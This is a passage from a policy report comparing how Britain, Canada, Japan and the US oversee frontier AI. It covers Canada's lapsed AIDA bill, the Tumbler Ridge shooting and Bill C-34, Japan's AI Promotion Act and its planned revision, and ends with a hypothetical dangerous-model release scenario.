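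Close relations can also make a government look less independent. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest but did not accuse Clifford of passing on information. A system that relies on companies' goodwill needs the public to believe that officials would be willing to lose that goodwill.

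American experience offers little evidence that legal powers would end cooperation. The June order against Anthropic ended with the company promising officials more access to its models. The comparison is imperfect because Britain has less to threaten developers with, but it suggests that developers can remain frank with testers even when there is a regulator. Parliament could keep AISI as a research body and give another authority a power to demand access that it could use only if a developer refused.

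Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British companies become trusted testers of AI, and that it lead research on ways to verify developers' claims. The field already supports 12,500 British jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. If developers and foreign governments came to rely on British tools and testers, they would have more to lose by shutting AISI out. This would take years, though, and AISI still could not assess a model without access to it.

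A power to stop a release would also work better against some companies than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a British authority could question its staff and enforce an order. The authority could tell OpenAI and Anthropic to cut off customers in Britain, and they would lose the income from those customers if they obeyed. Neither order would stop an agent running on American computers from attacking a British target.

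## Canada: federal policy after the failure of its AI bill

From June 2022 to January 2025, Canada's Parliament considered a bill that would have let a minister order people to stop using a dangerous AI system, a power British ministers still lack. The bill lapsed, and the present government has chosen not to revive it. Canada therefore has no federal statute on frontier AI, although a bill now in committee would regulate the chatbots that frontier developers offer to the public.

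### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. According to Gowling WLG's *The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)*, the act's two purposes were to set common requirements for AI across Canada and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people.

Most of AIDA's duties concerned "high-impact" systems, which the government was to define later by regulation. Whoever was responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, check that the precautions worked, keep records and publish a plain description of it. They would also have had to tell the minister if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

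The minister could have demanded records, required an audit, or ordered a company to stop using or offering a high-impact system. To issue a stop order, the minister would have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that the system created a serious risk of imminent harm, and would not have had to persuade a judge first. The US Commerce Department would have to do so under Anthropic's draft bill. According to BLG (2022), a law firm, the government could have enforced the minister's orders as orders of the Federal Court. A company that broke the main duties could have been fined up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as knowingly offering a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did, the maximum would have risen to C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

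The government wrote the bill before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and included no separate rules for general-purpose models. A year later, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent amendments to the House of Commons committee studying the bill. They would have required developers to assess and reduce foreseeable harms before putting a general-purpose system on the market. Champagne also proposed a list of high-impact uses, including hiring, health care and policing.

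Companies and civil-society groups both disliked the bill, for different reasons. In a committee exchange published by openparliament.ca, a member reported "a great deal of unease" in the industry about AIDA's lack of detail and the criminal liability it imposed. Companies could hardly prepare for offences under rules the government had not yet written. Civil-society groups thought the minister would have too much discretion and too little independence from the industry. The bill's AI and Data Commissioner would have been an official in the minister's department, which also promoted Canadian AI companies.

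Champagne warned the committee that delay would leave AI systems "unregulated in Canada for many more years" (quoted in Fasken, 2023). The committee was still working on Bill C-27, and had spent much of its time on the privacy provisions, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the parliamentary session, and the unfinished bill lapsed. The government had put AI and privacy in one bill, so disagreement over either could delay both.

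### What the lapse left in place

Champagne had introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023 to cover the period before AIDA took effect. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks and test their systems against attack. For systems open to the public, they also promise outside audits before release. Toronto-based Cohere was an early signatory. With AIDA gone, no law is set to replace the code.

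The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million from that year's budget. Its mandate included testing models, but The Logic reported that officials were still deciding which risks to look for and whether to seek access to models before their release. The institute says it pays outside experts to do research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and runs projects for the government, including joint tests with foreign institutes and guidance for developers.

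Research has taken a large share of the money. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records a C$27 million agreement to fund AI safety research until March 2029. If that money came from the original budget, less than half was left for testing and other work. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* mentions ten projects announced in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and making models follow human values. Even if the research is good, it does not give Canadian testers access to an unreleased frontier model.

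The institute has no statutory power to demand a model or delay a release. It may learn more about frontier models from other governments than from developers. Canada and Australia have agreed to exchange information on AI risks, methods and evaluations, according to the Australian Government. A similar exchange with AISI would be more useful, but only while AISI keeps its early access to models and is free to share what it finds.

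Canada's older laws also apply to AI companies. The federal Privacy Commissioner can investigate how a developer uses Canadians' personal information but cannot fine the developer. The Criminal Code covers people who use AI for fraud, threats or hacking. The Competition Act prohibits misleading claims about a product, so Canadian authorities could bring a case over a company's safety promises, much as California has done against OpenAI. All of these laws deal with what a company or a user has already done, and none gives officials the right to examine a model for dangerous capabilities before its release.

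### Evan Solomon's middle course

Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon said he would introduce privacy legislation but would not bring back AIDA. The Logic reported that he described a middle course between the United States and China, which see any regulation as a constraint, and the European Union, whose rules critics call "too stifling on innovation". Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* quotes him describing good rules as "light, tight, and right".

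Solomon had promised a national AI strategy by the end of 2025 but published it in June 2026. Narcity's *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says* reports that public debate had meanwhile shifted from adopting AI towards safety. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) treats the two as compatible, arguing that people will not use AI they do not trust. Half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and only 12% of businesses were using it to produce goods or services. The government wants to raise that share to 60% by 2034.

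The strategy's measures for advanced models rely on spending and cooperation. The government promised

- another C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, to track risks, do research and evaluate models openly;
- work with frontier developers and other countries to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats;
- a certification scheme to help buyers recognise trustworthy AI products.

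None of these requires developers to do anything. The government also put far more money into increasing the use of AI than into checking it. CFA's *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* reports that the strategy gave no further detail on legislation to prevent harm from AI.

Solomon has since spoken more urgently about frontier AI. In September he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing", though he did not answer directly when asked whether AI posed an existential risk. The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that he also announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to develop a safer kind of AI. If LawZero succeeds, developers could copy its safer design, but no Canadian law would require them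 to use it.

AI minister Solomon's main proposal for frontier risk is international. By September he had discussed a new AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (The Canadian Press, 2026). Canada signed the Paris Call in November, and on 3 December Solomon told reporters that a global AI safety board was needed very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

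Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body that recommends financial rules but leaves each country to enforce them. If an AI board worked the same way, it could agree that no developer should release a model with certain abilities, but Canada would still have no authority to apply that decision to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an attacker shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. She had used ChatGPT. The dispute with OpenAI is about what the company knew before the attack and why it did not tell the police.

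The most damaging account comes from a newsletter, AI Governance Lead (2026), which reports that OpenAI's systems flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning" and that members of the safety team recommended notifying Canadian authorities. If so, the company had a warning about eight months before the attack. The newsletter is repeating other reports, which makes it weak evidence for such a serious charge. The public cannot check the claim against the conversations, and OpenAI has asked a judge to keep the chat records sealed, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

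No federal AI law required OpenAI to report what it had seen. Canada's privacy statute lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require it to. Courts may still decide that OpenAI should have warned someone, since a company can be negligent without breaking a specific reporting rule.

After the shooting, federal officials met OpenAI and ministers signalled that they might act. OpenAI later told the government that it was strengthening its criteria for referring users to the police, according to arcanistzed's blog post *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. Ministers had no AI statute that let them fine the company or write those criteria themselves. They could embarrass OpenAI in public and threaten to legislate, and that seems to have been enough to get a promise about future cases. But OpenAI still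 sets the criteria, and no federal law prevents it from relaxing them once public attention fades.

OpenAI has resisted British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who has stronger powers than the ministers. The commissioner's office ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported the challenge on 30 October, more than eight months after the shooting. Ministers had obtained their promise more quickly, but OpenAI was willing to give it. The commissioner wanted evidence that could be used against the company, which OpenAI had good reason to withhold unless compelled.

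British Columbia's government retained law firms in Canada and the United States in July, according to *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel* (Hitchins, 2026). In September, it sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

AFP's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026) reported that families had already sued in California. A judgment there would be easier to enforce because OpenAI is based in the state, but suing in the United States exposes the families to American defences. McIntyre reports that OpenAI wants conversations with AI to receive the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. The families could therefore lose on American constitutional grounds, even though the shooting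 happened in Canada.

### Bill C-34 and the missing duty to tell the police

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill is best known for its proposed ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but it would also impose binding duties on large public chatbots. Ministers introduced a separate privacy bill the same month, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026).

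According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products communicate harmful content, pose as licensed professionals, encourage violence or manipulate users into emotional attachment. A new Digital Safety Commission could summon witnesses, enter premises with a warrant and issue compliance orders that the Federal Court could enforce.

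| | AIDA | Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | In committee |
| AI systems covered | High-impact systems and, under the 2023 amendments, general-purpose ones | Public chatbots that can simulate a human-like relationship |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks | Reduce harmful content and behaviour, and step in during a crisis |
| Telling the authorities | Notify the minister of material harm | Publish any criteria for notifying the police |
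| Stopping a system | Minister's order, over a serious risk of imminent harm | Orders to comply with the act |
| Highest fine for a company | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater | C$20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is greater |

C-34's maximum penalty for violations that are not offences is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. A developer with US$2 billion in global revenue could owe US$60 million, sixty times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

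If C-34 had been in force in June 2025 and had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to make the chatbot break off a conversation at once when a user expressed an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. OpenAI would also have had to publish a safety plan containing its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, and statistics on how often it did so.

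But the words "if any" mean that the bill itself would not require OpenAI to have such criteria or to call the police. The government could perhaps fill this gap by regulation, because the bill lets it prescribe further emergency measures. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist, who writes on Canadian internet law, observes that ministers have left dozens of key issues to regulation.

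A serious argument against compulsory reporting is that it could flood the police with false alarms. If a company flagged 100,000 violent conversations a year and ten of those users went on to attack someone, reporting every flag would give the police 9,999 false alarms for each real threat. Many people would come under suspicion for writing fiction or venting anger. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* raises this concern about police review even over the bill's present disclosure rule. A duty limited to credible threats that a trained person had reviewed would reduce false alarms, and would have covered Tumbler Ridge if the account of the safety team's advice is accurate.

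C-34 does much less about the dangers that concern AISI or the US government. Its seven categories of harmful content include incitement to violence and material that sexually exploits children, but not a model's ability to hack into a power station. It also applies only to services that the public can use, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests before the Hugging Face break-in.

The bill has a better chance of passing than any of the frontier AI bills in the US Congress. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the government has a majority and that the committee will consider amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister in charge of the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before the committee.

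### Light rules, a binding law and Cohere

Solomon's case for light rules is mainly economic. He argues that overregulation drives away companies and capital, and that Canadian businesses must be able to compete. AIDA's scope partly supports his argument, because its duties would have applied to many companies besides a few giant developers. Canada has more than 3,500 companies developing AI, and a small firm selling software to screen job applicants could have faced legal costs that would be minor for OpenAI.

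Canada also has to consider how the US government would react to an AI law. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on digital companies, and Canada withdrew the tax within days. A Canadian law on frontier models would apply almost entirely to American companies and could provoke a similar response.

Critics answer that the government is giving the industry's warnings too much weight. One witness told the Senate of Canada that legislators could not simply accept lobbyists' claims that any regulation would stifle innovation. Another told the House of Commons that smarter-than-human AI was the biggest threat to Canadians' safety and that the country should start preparing for it now. In a 2025 survey by the pollster Leger, 85% of Canadians wanted some regulation, but that figure does not show whether they want frontier models licensed or only better privacy rules.

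In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada justifies the bill by saying that voluntary action "has not kept pace" with online harms, which is also one of the best arguments against relying on cooperation. The government has not explained why voluntary action should work better for frontier models, which are changing faster and which Canadian officials understand less well. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called C-34 an "important first step" but wanted more, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026).

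In its national strategy, the government boasts that Canada has "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", presumably meaning Cohere. Yet Cohere's models fall below the computing threshold in the three American state laws. If Parliament copied that threshold, its law would apply to the large American developers and, for now, to no Canadian company. Solomon's worry about Canadian competitiveness is therefore a weak objection to a narrow frontier law, though a good one to another AIDA. Cohere could cross the threshold later, but the same duties would be reasonable for a company training models at that scale.

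Having a domestic developer also gives Canada some practical influence. The strategy calls for the government to act as an anchor customer for Canadian AI companies, so it could make outside testing a condition of its contracts with Cohere. If an American developer withdrew a product rather than obey a Canadian law, some customers could switch to Cohere, which would make threats to withdraw less effective. But Cohere cannot replace a frontier model for the most demanding work, and contracts with Cohere give the government no control over the more capable models that Canadians import.

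The government's interest in Cohere's success is also a reason to keep oversight away from the minister who promotes the industry. AIDA failed to do this. Just Security suggests judging control of AI by whether it is rule-bound, transparent and open to review, rather than by how light or heavy the regulation is. C-34 does reasonably well on that test because it would create a separate commission with published duties and orders that courts can enforce. In September, Solomon promised a technology super-regulator "with teeth" (Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). Parliament could later extend the commission's authority to frontier models, but the commission would need specialists who can test for hacking or biological risks, and its planned work on online harms would give it little reason to hire them.

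## Japan: the AI Promotion Act

Unlike Canada, whose federal bill on frontier AI lapsed, Japan has had a statute since 2025, the AI Promotion Act. The Act lets the government investigate harm from AI and advise companies, but it contains no penalties, even for companies that ignore the advice. In November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add enforceable orders.

### What companies must do under the act

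The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the act on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The official English text is Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). The act's stated purpose is to promote AI to improve citizens' lives and the economy. It first mentions risk in Article 3, which states that misuse of AI could lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency in response. The act has no separate rules for frontier models, so OpenAI is subject to the same provisions as other businesses that use AI in their services.

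Four parts of it matter for oversight:

- Under Article 7, companies that use AI or sell products based on it "must cooperate" with the government's AI measures.
- Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines in line with international norms.
- Article 16 tells it to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed citizens' rights, and give companies guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures".
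- The last two chapters provide for an AI Basic Plan and a headquarters to carry it out, with the Prime Minister as chair and every other minister as a member.

The duty in Article 7 is firmer than the one on ordinary citizens, who need only "endeavor" to cooperate. But Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide by practising lawyers, describes the obligations on private companies as limited, and no article sets a fine for breaching them. The headquarters can request documents from ministries and public agencies, but it can only ask anyone else to cooperate, and only when it finds this "particularly necessary".

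### Why Japan put promotion first

Japan might have chosen a stricter law than the AI Promotion Act. In early 2024 the government signalled a preference for strong regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. That February, lawyers and a law professor working with the ruling Liberal Democratic Party asked whether Japan needed binding rules for frontier models, since Europe, the United States and China were all moving towards them (Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, 2024, *Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI*).

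A year later, the *Interim Report: Summary* from the government's AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group proposed a milder mix of existing laws and guidelines, with each industry's regulator overseeing AI in that industry. It also advised the government to keep studying whether future risks would require further measures.

Slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs AI policy, gave two official reasons for the Act: Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, and many of its people were anxious about it (Cabinet Office of Japan, *State of Deliberations in the AI Strategy Expert Panel*, 2025). The communications ministry's 2025 white paper found that 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The official English *Outline of the Act*, from Japanese Law Translation, states the government's ambition for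 Japan to be "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

Relying on existing law makes sense for ordinary uses of AI. Medical device rules already apply when a hospital buys diagnostic software, and a second set of AI rules might add cost without making patients safer. The reasoning is weaker for frontier models. An expert on the government's current working group pointed out that industry laws mostly regulate how people use a product, which leaves no rules for developing a model or experimenting with it. Those laws would not have covered the experiment that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

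### How advice can bind a company

Japanese ministries have long relied on administrative guidance, in which officials ask a company to do something without issuing a legal order. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials from punishing a company for refusing. Many companies comply anyway, because they will need the same ministry's goodwill to get a licence, a subsidy or a contract.

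Suppose a Japanese bank uses an AI model to approve loans, and the Financial Services Agency asks it to check the model for bias. The request is voluntary, so the bank could decline, but the agency also supervises its lending and can inspect the bank or order improvements under banking law.

The government can also press a company by naming it publicly or by attaching safety conditions to government purchases of AI. The AI Promotion Act does not expressly mention public naming, but Article 16's "other necessary measures" may cover it. The study group's interim report treated government purchasing separately from regulation.

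Most of this works less well on a foreign developer. OpenAI needs neither a Japanese licence to offer ChatGPT nor funding from a Japanese ministry, though it has customers and an office in Japan and so could be hurt by a public dispute. A regulator with a relevant statute can do more. In June 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission cautioned OpenAI about collecting sensitive personal data without consent, and it could have used its powers under the privacy law if the company did not respond. No Japanese regulator has an equivalent law on whether a model can help someone attack a power station.

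Foreign governments can also make decisions that Japan has no means to influence. When the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut down two models in June 2026, Japanese users lost access to them too.

### Grok and the companies that did not cooperate

In early 2026, users of Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's social network X, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. Japan's new act seemed to apply to the case. Reuters reported on 16 January that the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no reply. Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing changed.

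Article 16 covers this kind of request, because the images infringed people's rights and the government was advising a company on how to prevent that. X could still refuse without a penalty under the act. That week X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Japan's request probably had little to do with that decision, because Britain's media regulator had already opened an investigation and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

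On 18 November a Cabinet Office working group circulated an outline for changing the act. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports in *Outline for Revising the AI Act* (2026) that, according to this document, some companies had not cooperated with a voluntary government inquiry under Article 16. The outline did not identify the companies or the inquiry, so it is unclear whether X was one of them.

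This is better evidence about the act than the Grok case, because it comes from the government and concerns information, the first thing any overseer needs. Under Article 7, these companies "must cooperate", but some of them did not. The working group also did not name them in its document, although publicity is one of the few sanctions the government has.

### The Basic Plan and the guidelines

The act leaves most of the detail to documents that the government can change without going through the Diet. The Cabinet adopted the first of these, the AI Basic Plan, in December 2025. Its three principles, listed in the OECD database of AI policies, include promoting innovation while reducing risk and adapting quickly to change. Of the plan's four policies, only making AI more trustworthy directly concerns safety. The other three are to use AI, to develop it and to prepare society to work alongside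 it.

The government was already consulting on a new draft in June 2026. Speed is useful because an AI plan can be out of date within months, but the Japan Association of New Economy's *Comments on the Draft AI Basic Plan* (2026) objected that companies had less than a week to respond and asked for about a month. The association had made the same complaint about the guidelines the government wrote under Article 13.

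Those guidelines are separate from the older *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the communications and industry ministries first published in April 2024. The business guidelines set out ten principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, for AI developers and for companies that provide or use AI services to follow. Each company can decide how to apply them. There are no penalties for ignoring the guidelines, though a Japanese court might take them into account when deciding whether a company had been careful enough.

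The ministries are now revising the list of risks in the business guidelines. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Risk Working Group Moves Towards a Classification* (2026) reports that an expert group met three times on this between August and October 2026, and that the officials supporting it kept their papers private each time. Companies do not yet know how the government will rank the risks they are expected to manage.

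A further set of principles, on transparency for developers and providers of generative AI, went to an expert panel on 18 August 2026. They respond partly to fears that developers are training on copyrighted work. The Communist Party's newspaper called them toothless because they have neither legal force nor penalties (Shimbun Akahata, *Generative AI Rules Gutted*, 2026). Its description of the legal position is accurate, though the newspaper opposes the government on most things. Artists and publishers who want to know whether a developer used their work can ask the developer, which need not answer, or sue under copyright law.

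### The Japan AI Safety Institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. Minutes of a Cabinet Office of Japan expert panel meeting (2025) list Akiko Murakami as its director. The institute writes guides to AI evaluation and red-teaming, and takes part in joint tests with foreign counterparts. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government said it wanted to double that number quickly and eventually match the roughly 200 at Britain's AISI.

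Japan's AI Safety Institute depends on developers for access to models. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on ways to evaluate AI, but the AI Promotion Act gives it no right to see a model before or after release. According to the working group's outline, the institute evaluates the safety of AI models, but it has not published anything comparable to the UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

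More staff would let the institute test more models but would not guarantee it access to them, as AISI's experience in September showed. The Japanese government's outline would expand the institute's role but does not specify by how much.

### The Hiroshima Process and its reports

Japan has influenced international rules for frontier AI more than its own law suggests. As G7 chair in 2023, it used that year's summit to start the Hiroshima AI Process. In October the seven governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, protecting model weights, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

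The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation made up mostly of wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common set of questions in seven areas:

- how they identify and evaluate risks;
- how they manage those risks and secure their systems;
- what they publish about their models;
- how they govern themselves and handle incidents;
- how they label AI-generated content;
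- what safety research they fund;
- how their work serves wider human interests.

Thirteen companies initially promised to report. Seven were Japanese, including NTT, NEC and SoftBank, and six were American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta and xAI were not among them. Twenty organisations had reported by April 2025, when the OECD published the first answers.

All the companies answer the same questions, so a reader can compare, for example, which ones use outside testers. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because developers organize them as they choose. But each company describes its own conduct, and the OECD does not audit the answers. A company can also leave the scheme without penalty. The reports describe general practices, so they are little help to an official who needs to know whether a particular model is dangerous now.

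The reports could matter more if national law recognised them. Anthropic's Japanese branch suggested to the working group that a Hiroshima report should count towards any legal reporting duty. A company would then write one report for several governments, and a false or missing answer could have consequences in Japan. Officials would still need to ask for details that a company would not want to publish.

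### The November bill

The government began reviewing the act barely a year after it took full effect. The working group first met on 28 October 2026, and *Government Working Group Drafts Safety Duties for High-Performance AI* (2026), also from Nihon Jiji Shimbun, summarises the minutes. Members thought Article 16's voluntary approach worked in some respects and not in others, and one suggested it might be time to make some disclosures compulsory. Others asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was likely but had not yet happened, since Article 16 deals with rights that have already been infringed.

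On 27 November the panel outlined a bill. Developers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a report by Japan's Jiji Press. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed them.

| | AI Promotion Act | Proposed changes |
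|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Any business that uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI that people in Japan use to a certain extent |
| Main duty | Cooperate with government measures | Take measures to keep the AI safe |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Report to the government |
| Government requests for information | Voluntary in practice | Compulsory |
| If a company ignores advice | No penalty | The government may issue an order |
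| If a company disobeys an order | The act provides for no orders | Penalty |

The 18 November outline deliberately makes penalties indirect. Having poor safeguards would not be a crime in itself, and a developer would face a penalty only if it failed to report or refused to follow government instructions. This gives companies a chance to repair faults and spares officials from defining every precaution in advance. It also means that a developer whose first mistake causes a disaster might not be punished for that mistake. Some members of the working group had raised stronger options, including emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

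The only published figures for the penalties come from an article on a small technology site and should be treated with caution. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen, about $628,000, and mentions on-site inspections and up to a year in prison for individuals. If that is right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million, and only 0.03% of the revenue of a developer that earns $2 billion a year. For such a developer, the threat of prison for managers in Tokyo might be a stronger deterrent than the fine.

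Foreign developers are the outline's main target and its main difficulty. It would cover any sufficiently capable service with enough Japanese users, wherever the company is based. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops language models, told the working group that a law that did not reach foreign companies and servers would put the burden on Japanese ones. Japan could probably enforce a fine against a company with an office and customers in Tokyo, but it would have more trouble with a developer that has neither, or with an open-weight model.

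The American companies disagreed about what the bill should require. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary action was not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including risk reports every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release, and to limit incident reporting to cases such as incidents that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Google's limit, like California's reporting threshold, would probably exclude an attack such as the one on Hugging Face.

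The outline still rejects regulating AI development as such and keeps the aim of making Japan more competitive. It would apply only to the most capable systems and to a few severe risks, mainly cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. It requires neither a licence nor testing before release. The government has not yet decided how capable a model must be before the duties apply, and some members doubted that computing power would remain a good measure.

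Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi committed the government to the review on 9 November, at an international meeting on AI security organised by France. A separate government council on AI and digital reform also has the act on its agenda, but will not work out the details of stronger AI governance until after the New Year (Akinai 2026, *AI and Digital Reform Council Holds First Meeting*). The government intends to finish the bill early and send it to the Diet. Until the Diet passes it, a developer that declines to answer an Article 16 inquiry is in the same position as the companies that have already declined.

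## How the four governments could respond to the same dangerous model

The four systems are easier to compare when each government faces the same model on the same dates. The case that follows is invented.

On 7 December 2026, an American developer with billions of dollars in revenue finishes testing a new closed model. The tests show that the model can break into a water company's control systems and cut off the supply without human help. The developer has built filters to block such requests, and its managers think the filters are good enough. They plan to release the model worldwide in 45 days, on 21 January 2027. The company has voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and AISI.

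### Day 1: who would know

The developer does not have to tell any of the four governments about a worrying test result. US state laws require developers to report incidents, but a test result does not count as one. An employee on the risk team could go to California's attorney general, and state law would protect them from punishment. Otherwise, officials depend on the company to tell them voluntarily.

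Only the American government has a general power that it might use to demand the test results. That power is Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which was the basis of Biden's reporting duty. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that Congress meant this power to be used to find weak points in supply chains, and that it does not comfortably cover making a company hand over a model. Their objection is weaker when officials want only test results, as Biden's officials did.

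The act may also be about to lapse. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and its few permanent provisions do not include the power to demand information. Congress almost certainly renewed it, because a draft spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension and the US Department of Energy announced new funding under the act on 8 October. But the spending law that Congress passed runs only to 11 December, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If the extension ends on the same date, the president would lose the power to demand information on day 5 unless Congress acted again.

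Britain and Canada have no comparable power over developers. Japan could send the company an inquiry under the AI Promotion Act, but the company could decline to answer without penalty, and Japanese officials would have no reason to send one on day 1.

### Day 30: who could test the model and forbid its release

Suppose the developer gives CAISI the model in mid-December, and CAISI confirms the result by 5 January. The NSA and other agencies would then know too. AISI could run its own tests if the developer agreed and Washington did not object. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it is uncertain whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Canadian and Japanese officials would probably hear about the danger from CAISI or AISI, if they heard at all.

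An early warning is useful even to a government that cannot stop the release. Ball and Frazier suggest that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, could use an existing emergency fund to help vulnerable organisations find flaws and look for intruders. CISA would first have to conclude that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. The other governments could warn their own water companies if they had received a warning themselves.

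If American officials wanted more time, they would probably first ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6. If the developer refused, the Commerce Department could send an export-control letter like the one in June, though it would have the same legal weaknesses. The department might also consider two broader powers.

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Officials could plausibly use it to buy early access to the model, which they could then use to search for flaws in water systems. Using Title I to stop the release would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to invoke its power to "allocate" services and argue that national defence required all of the model's capacity. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, reports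 that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. He adds that courts are sceptical when officials claim vast authority from vague laws, as the Supreme Court was when it struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

Because refusing could be a crime, the developer would probably obey under protest and ask for a temporary court order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days, so a ruling might come before 21 January. No president has used Title I to keep a model from the public. In February, Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic to get a model for the military, which is nearly the opposite aim. But as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can change a company's behaviour even if the government would lose in court.

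The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. Harvard Law Review notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, so the law might reach the developer's foreign customers. The law is a poor basis for stopping an American company from serving Americans. It also forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. No president has used IEEPA to block an American frontier model, and Ball and Frazier doubt that courts would accept it as the basis for a review system.

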